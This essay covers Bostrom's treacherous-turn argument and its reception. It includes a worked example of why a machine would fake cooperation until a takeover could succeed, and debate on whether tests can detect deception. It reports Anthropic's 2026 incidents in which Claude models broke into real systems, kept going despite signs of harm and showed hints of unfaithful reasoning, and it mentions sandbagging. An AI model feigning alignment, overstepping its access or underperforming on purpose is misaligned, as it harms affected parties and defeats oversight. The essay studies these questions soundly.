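Bostrom warns that testing a machine before trusting it with much power may not reveal whether it is safe. In what he calls the treacherous turn, a system behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong, even if those goals have not changed.

Suppose a paper-clip machine could make 100 billion clips after a successful takeover and none after a failed one. If its chance of success today is 1%, an attempt now would yield 1 billion clips on average. If a year of cooperation would raise that chance to 50%, with a 5% risk that people switch it off in the meantime, waiting would yield an average of 47.5 billion. So the machine cooperates for now, and it appears helpful to its overseers.

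On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the philosopher John Danaher called the chapter containing this argument the most important in the book, though he expected critics to attack some of its reasoning. In a 2015 post carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he compared the argument with a defence of belief in God. Critics of religion argue that some suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. The drawback of this reply is that God might also have unknown reasons to lie in scripture.

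Danaher thought Bostrom's argument had a similar drawback. If good behaviour is no evidence of good goals, people can't learn much from any test. He suggested that IBM's Watson, the computer system that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, might already be hiding how capable it was. Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, replied that people know enough about how existing systems work to rule this out. Danaher conceded the point about Watson, but still doubted that anyone would notice when a more advanced machine began to deceive. He concluded that either Bostrom's worry is absurd or people should be far more suspicious of AI projects than they are.

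The value of a test depends on how often a deceptive machine would fail it, so Bostrom can accept that tests are informative for clumsy machines and deny it only for very capable ones. Suppose an engineer thinks a machine is equally likely to be safe or deceptive, and that a safe one always passes. If a deceptive one has a 20% chance of failing each test, ten passes in a row raise the probability that the machine is safe from 50% to about 90%. If a deceptive one never fails, even ten thousand passes leave the probability at 50%. For very capable machines, engineers would need other evidence, such as measurements of what happens inside the machine.

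Garfinkel expected machines to deceive clumsily before they learned to deceive well. He told Lempel and colleagues that children lie often and badly before they learn to lie well, and that one robotic gripper had already learned to look as if it was holding an object when it wasn't. If a hundred machines each had a 90% chance of getting away with a deception, the chance that all of them would succeed is about 0.003%. This is reassuring if progress is gradual and developers respond to what they find, but much less so if abilities jump or developers fix only the deceptions they can see.

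### What recent models have done

"An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) provides some evidence about how capable models behave when a limit on them fails. It examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information, and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

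The company found that models were reckless, continuing to pursue a task even when this could do harm, and that their reasoning was biased, interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. When investigators reran parts of the incident with stronger signs, it acknowledged possible harm more readily but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

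All this is evidence of steering, because the models pursued an outcome for hours and found new means when old ones failed, including access and accounts that were useful only for the task. It is not evidence that they felt desire, and the testers set the objective. The models also did not behave like the paper-clip machine in its later stages. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination with other agents and no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. In some cases, the models tried to stop the task.

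The models did not conceal their actions in these four cases, which is evidence against a treacherous turn, although a good enough deception would look the same from outside. The investigators therefore also examined the models' internal activity and found weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote sometimes didn't match its internal state. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In July, the company accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but later said it should not have relied on those statements alone.

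The incidents support Bostrom's emphasis on motivation, because an ordinary mistake removed the limit and the outcome then depended on the models' behaviour. They also fit Garfinkel's expectation that smaller failures would give developers a warning. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates may not carry over to ordinary use, since an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly thought the setting was fake. But Anthropic's tests before releasing Mythos 5 had not revealed a problem this severe.

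## The book's early reception and Roberts's later view

The first readers of *Superintelligence* had no incidents like these to examine, and many came across the argument in the press before they saw the book. Slate ran an excerpt under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines", although it was about how intelligence relates to goals. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, linked to the excerpt and said the book would support readers' "fears of Skynet", the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

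Anyone who compares the paper-clip machine to Skynet misreads the argument, because Skynet is hostile to people and the paper-clip machine is not. In *A Difficult Topic*, Bostrom (2015) complained that people turn any complex new idea into a familiar cliché, and that for "some bizarre reason" they bring up science fiction whenever the future of machine intelligence is discussed. His complaint is fair, but his own paper-clip story is also easy to remember as science fiction.

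### What the reviewers made of it

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, accepted most of Bostrom's argument. In his review for the journal Futures, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he also said that opinion pieces in the media often misrepresented Bostrom. He submitted the first version in September 2014, but the journal didn't publish it until August 2015, after almost a year of those opinion pieces.

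Ronald Bailey reviewed the book in the December 2014 issue of Reason, a libertarian magazine. In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a discussion of the review on the forum LessWrong, one reader began to revise his estimate of the risk, then reflected that people had probably reacted the same way in the 1950s. Another commenter thought that the alarming figure came from a misreading of Müller and Bostrom's survey. The survey's median date of 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level machines means that half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance by then. It doesn't mean that half of them, or even a tenth, expected such machines by 2022.

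In 2015, a writer on the blog of the philosophy podcast The Partially Examined Life doubted that anyone could build a superintelligence. The writer thought that this would require a deep understanding of human intelligence, which people would probably never gain. But human intelligence evolved by natural selection, without anyone understanding it, and engineers have since trained very capable language models whose workings they can explain only in part. The writer may have been right that intelligence will stay mysterious, but that would make Bostrom's problem worse, because a machine that nobody understands is harder to control.

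In a long review essay for the Journal of Evolution and Technology, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps for restricting the work to a few government-approved researchers. That goes further than the book's main recommendations, which are more research on control, international collaboration, and a commitment to develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

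The economist Joshua Gans took the risk seriously because AI experts disagreed about it. In Digitopoly's *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence* (2015), he wrote that economists would find the book familiar because it was essentially about regulation, its difficulties and its unintended consequences. Economists have long studied what happens when an owner hires a manager with different aims. If the owner pays a bonus for this year's profits, the manager may raise them by cutting maintenance that next year's profits depend on. Bostrom's example of a machine that paralyses people's faces to make them smile is a more extreme case of the same problem. The comparison has limits, because an owner can sack the manager or go to court, but a machine with a decisive strategic advantage would have no reason to obey the owner or the court.

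In November 2015 the New Yorker published "The Doomsday Invention", a long profile of Bostrom by Raffi Khatchadourian. Khatchadourian took the argument seriously and gave plenty of room to researchers who doubted it, without taking a side. In a conversation reported in the profile, Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he continued his research if he expected political systems to misuse it. Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

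Roberts's doubt that such a machine was feasible was therefore common enough among people who wrote about the subject. Caplan, another economist, held a stronger version of it. In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, he summed up his attitude as "I'll believe it when I see it", which he thought was the only sensible response to a prediction that contradicted everything he observed. But the views of a handful of reviewers, bloggers and podcast hosts don't show what the general public thought. Gans also shows that an economist's training didn't have to lead to Roberts's conclusion.

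### Roberts and Marcus

Roberts's own doubts are clearest in his interview with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, two weeks after the Bostrom episode. In an excerpt published by the blog Afflictor, Roberts asked why people were "so obsessed" with the threat of super AI, and named the worries of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom. He said it felt as if the obsession had started almost that week. Hawking had told the BBC on 2 December, the day after the Bostrom episode came out, that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

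Roberts thought there had been hardly any progress. He said nobody was close to understanding the brain or to making a machine that could think, learn or improve itself. He was wrong about learning, since programs had already learned to recognise objects in photographs and to play Atari games. He was much fairer about the history of the field, observing that people say a computer will never do some task and then call the task easy once a computer does it.

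Marcus didn't know why the worry had spread so suddenly, but he suggested that Bostrom's book might have caused it, or that exaggerated news stories had made AI seem closer than it was. A couple of years earlier, he had wanted to write about the danger for the New Yorker, but his editor had warned him that it would sound like science fiction and damage his reputation as a sober scientist. The New Yorker published its profile of Bostrom less than a year after Marcus told this story.

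Marcus then said that people should be worried anyway, because nobody knew how to control machines as they became more autonomous. A bug in a phone game might crash the phone, but a trading program connected to the stock market had cost one company a fortune within minutes, and programs that control trains could kill people. He assumed that machines would eventually be smarter than humans, but he disagreed with Hawking that humanity's end would simply follow. He said computers had so far been "indifferent to us".

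Marcus's case for precaution is easier to accept than Bostrom's because it doesn't require a takeover or even a clever machine. But a machine's indifference to people is little reassurance, since the paper-clip machine is also indifferent to them and still dangerous.

Marcus's predictions about timing have held up poorly. He told Roberts that people in the field expected nothing too exciting in the next decade, but ChatGPT appeared eight years later. He also said that Ray Kurzweil's forecast of true AI in about fifteen years was "not going to happen". Kurzweil's date, around 2029, hasn't arrived yet, but the mathematical results of 2026 make Marcus's confidence look misplaced.

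### What alarmed Roberts in 2023

Roberts recorded EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* on 6 March 2023 and published it on 3 April. Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer who studied consciousness for his doctorate. Near the start, Roberts told him, "You are the first person who has actually caused me to be alarmed". Roberts recalled Bostrom arguing that a very smart AI could trick people into doing what it wanted because it would understand them so well. He said that he had written a lengthy follow-up to the Bostrom episode, that he had been a sceptic, and that he used to say things like "just unplug it".

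Hoel had alarmed Roberts with an essay, "I am Bing, and I am evil", about the chatbot Microsoft had just released with its Bing search engine. In a long conversation with a New York Times reporter, the chatbot said that its secret name was Sydney, declared its love for him and told him to leave his wife. Hoel wrote in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person* that it did this without any prompting. On the programme he said, more carefully, that the reporter knew what he was getting and had perhaps "leaned into it". Roberts called the transcript one of the creepiest things he had ever read and at first wondered whether the reporter had made up Sydney's answers.

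The third thing that moved Roberts was a scene Hoel imagined from about 300,000 years ago, when several other human species lived on Earth. They sit around a campfire and invite *Homo sapiens* to join them because the newcomer has better tools and could make them more productive. Those other species are all gone, and Hoel thinks our ancestors probably exterminated them. Roberts said the image made the hair on his neck stand up and opened him to the possibility that the more analytical arguments "might carry some water".

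The campfire image is weak evidence. Researchers still argue about how far our ancestors caused the other species to disappear, and many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA, so the groups interbred as well as fought. AI also didn't evolve by competing for food and territory. But the image explains why people might welcome something that later replaces them. Each host at the campfire gains from the newcomer's tools in the short run, just as each company gains from a more capable AI, so people could give up control of the future without anyone deciding to.

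The Bing episode led Roberts to give up "just unplug it", which is odd because something like unplugging worked in that case. Microsoft quickly limited how long conversations could run and how much the chatbot could talk about itself. Roberts acknowledged this, telling Hoel that the real science fiction would be if the company tried to rein the chatbot in and couldn't. Hoel agreed that the models of the time were no threat in that way, because they got distracted and couldn't form plans, but he said they would start to be threatening if they got better at pursuing goals. His reassurance is now largely out of date, because the Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents pursued a single task for up to 34 hours.

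Bing showed that a large company could release a product without knowing how it would behave. That is enough to justify some alarm, whether or not Sydney felt anything.

### The doubts he kept

Roberts still raised skeptical arguments after his view shifted. Speaking as "the skeptic", he suggested to Hoel that the chatbot was not sentient and would not have desires. He described it as a slightly smarter version of the Gmail feature that suggests replies. If asked for a poem about love, he said, it would look at what usually follows "love is a" and choose a word, sometimes a surprising one.

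Hoel replied that the system contains no table of likely words. Engineers give a large neural network part of a text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its connections so that it would have predicted better. He compared this to alien neuroscientists who want to teach a child maths. The child gets half the answers right on a test, so the aliens rewire the child's brain until every answer is right. On a new test, with questions the child has never seen, the child gets 80%. The child has learned something general, but the aliens never explained any maths and can't say where in the brain the knowledge is. Similarly, a network has to learn a good deal about human motives to finish stories well.

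Hoel separated intelligence from consciousness. He argued that acting intelligently is enough to make a system intelligent, whereas a town on a film set is fake because you can't spend the night in its hotel. He doubted that language models were conscious, and thought this might make the worst outcome even worse, since if unconscious machines replaced people, nobody would be left to experience anything.

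The question of desires remains. Earlier in the conversation, Hoel had criticised Bostrom and others for being too specific, because people who hear about paper clips start to argue about the details of the factory. Yet to explain instrumental convergence, which he traced to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, he also needed a specific story, about an AI that is told only to carry a box across a room but has a reason to escape from its users. The argument doesn't depend on the AI feeling desires, but it does require a machine that pursues its task relentlessly, and Hoel admitted that Sydney had no goals beyond what people prompted it to do.

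Roberts later returned to his doubt. He said that in his "saner moments" he saw only a primitive text predictor, and that the chatbot's words felt sinister because he was imagining what they would mean if a person had said them. He was right about this, since a chatbot's declaration of love is poor evidence of either love or malice.

Roberts was more critical of proposed remedies. Hoel suggested that companies could give each new AI a broad test of mental ability and refuse to release one that beat every human on every part. Roberts teased him for being naive and asked whether the companies couldn't just train the AI to do badly on the test. He meant that the companies might cheat, but a capable AI might also do badly on purpose, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

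Roberts also said limiting the size of corporations was "a repugnant thought" to him, but he might consider it if he believed the human race was at stake. That is quite a large concession for an economist who favours free markets. He had little faith in politicians to respond well, and he warned that some people would use a threat like this to gain power.

Roberts and Hoel agreed that expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible results, was a bad guide here. Roberts cited the writer Nassim Taleb's rule that the first aim is to avoid ruin. Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of multiplying your money by ten and a 10% chance of taking all of it, so that on average you end up with nine times your stake. If you bet everything ten times in a row, the average result is about 3.5 billion times your stake, but you have only about a 35% chance of having any money left. Extinction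 is ruin for everyone, so this reasoning supports Bostrom's special treatment of existential risks. However, it doesn't show how likely extinction is, and a rule against every conceivable risk of ruin would forbid almost anything.

Religion again played a part in Roberts's thinking. In 2011 his faith had made him doubt that a scan could capture a whole person. In 2023 he told Hoel that if you believe human beings have a special role in the world, being replaced by something "better" is not a goal. The two beliefs are compatible, since he could doubt that the machines will work as promised and still care what happens if they do.

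Roberts interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky later that spring, and he also interviewed a sceptic, the economist Tyler Cowen. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) gives the programme's description of their conversation, in which Cowen argued that those who expect AI to destroy mankind needed to make a more convincing case, and that they were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that was far from certain. People insure their houses against fires that are very unlikely, so uncertainty alone can't settle the matter. Cowen's point about power is harder to answer, because a government that controlled the most capable machines could become the kind of permanent tyranny that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

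### A familiar word

Since then the subject has become ordinary, and a magazine editor would no longer tell a scientist that it was bad for his reputation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was a bestseller in 2025, and its title gives the conclusion more bluntly than Bostrom ever did. Bostrom appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast in July 2026, and Shortform's *#2525* (2026) summarised the episode.

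But people can buy a book out of curiosity or to argue with it, and they can use the word "superintelligence" without believing that a machine could take over. The clearest example is an order of 29 September, described in Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'..." (November 2026). It told US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI, without changing the legal definition. This usage includes even a chess program, which Bostrom's definition excludes.
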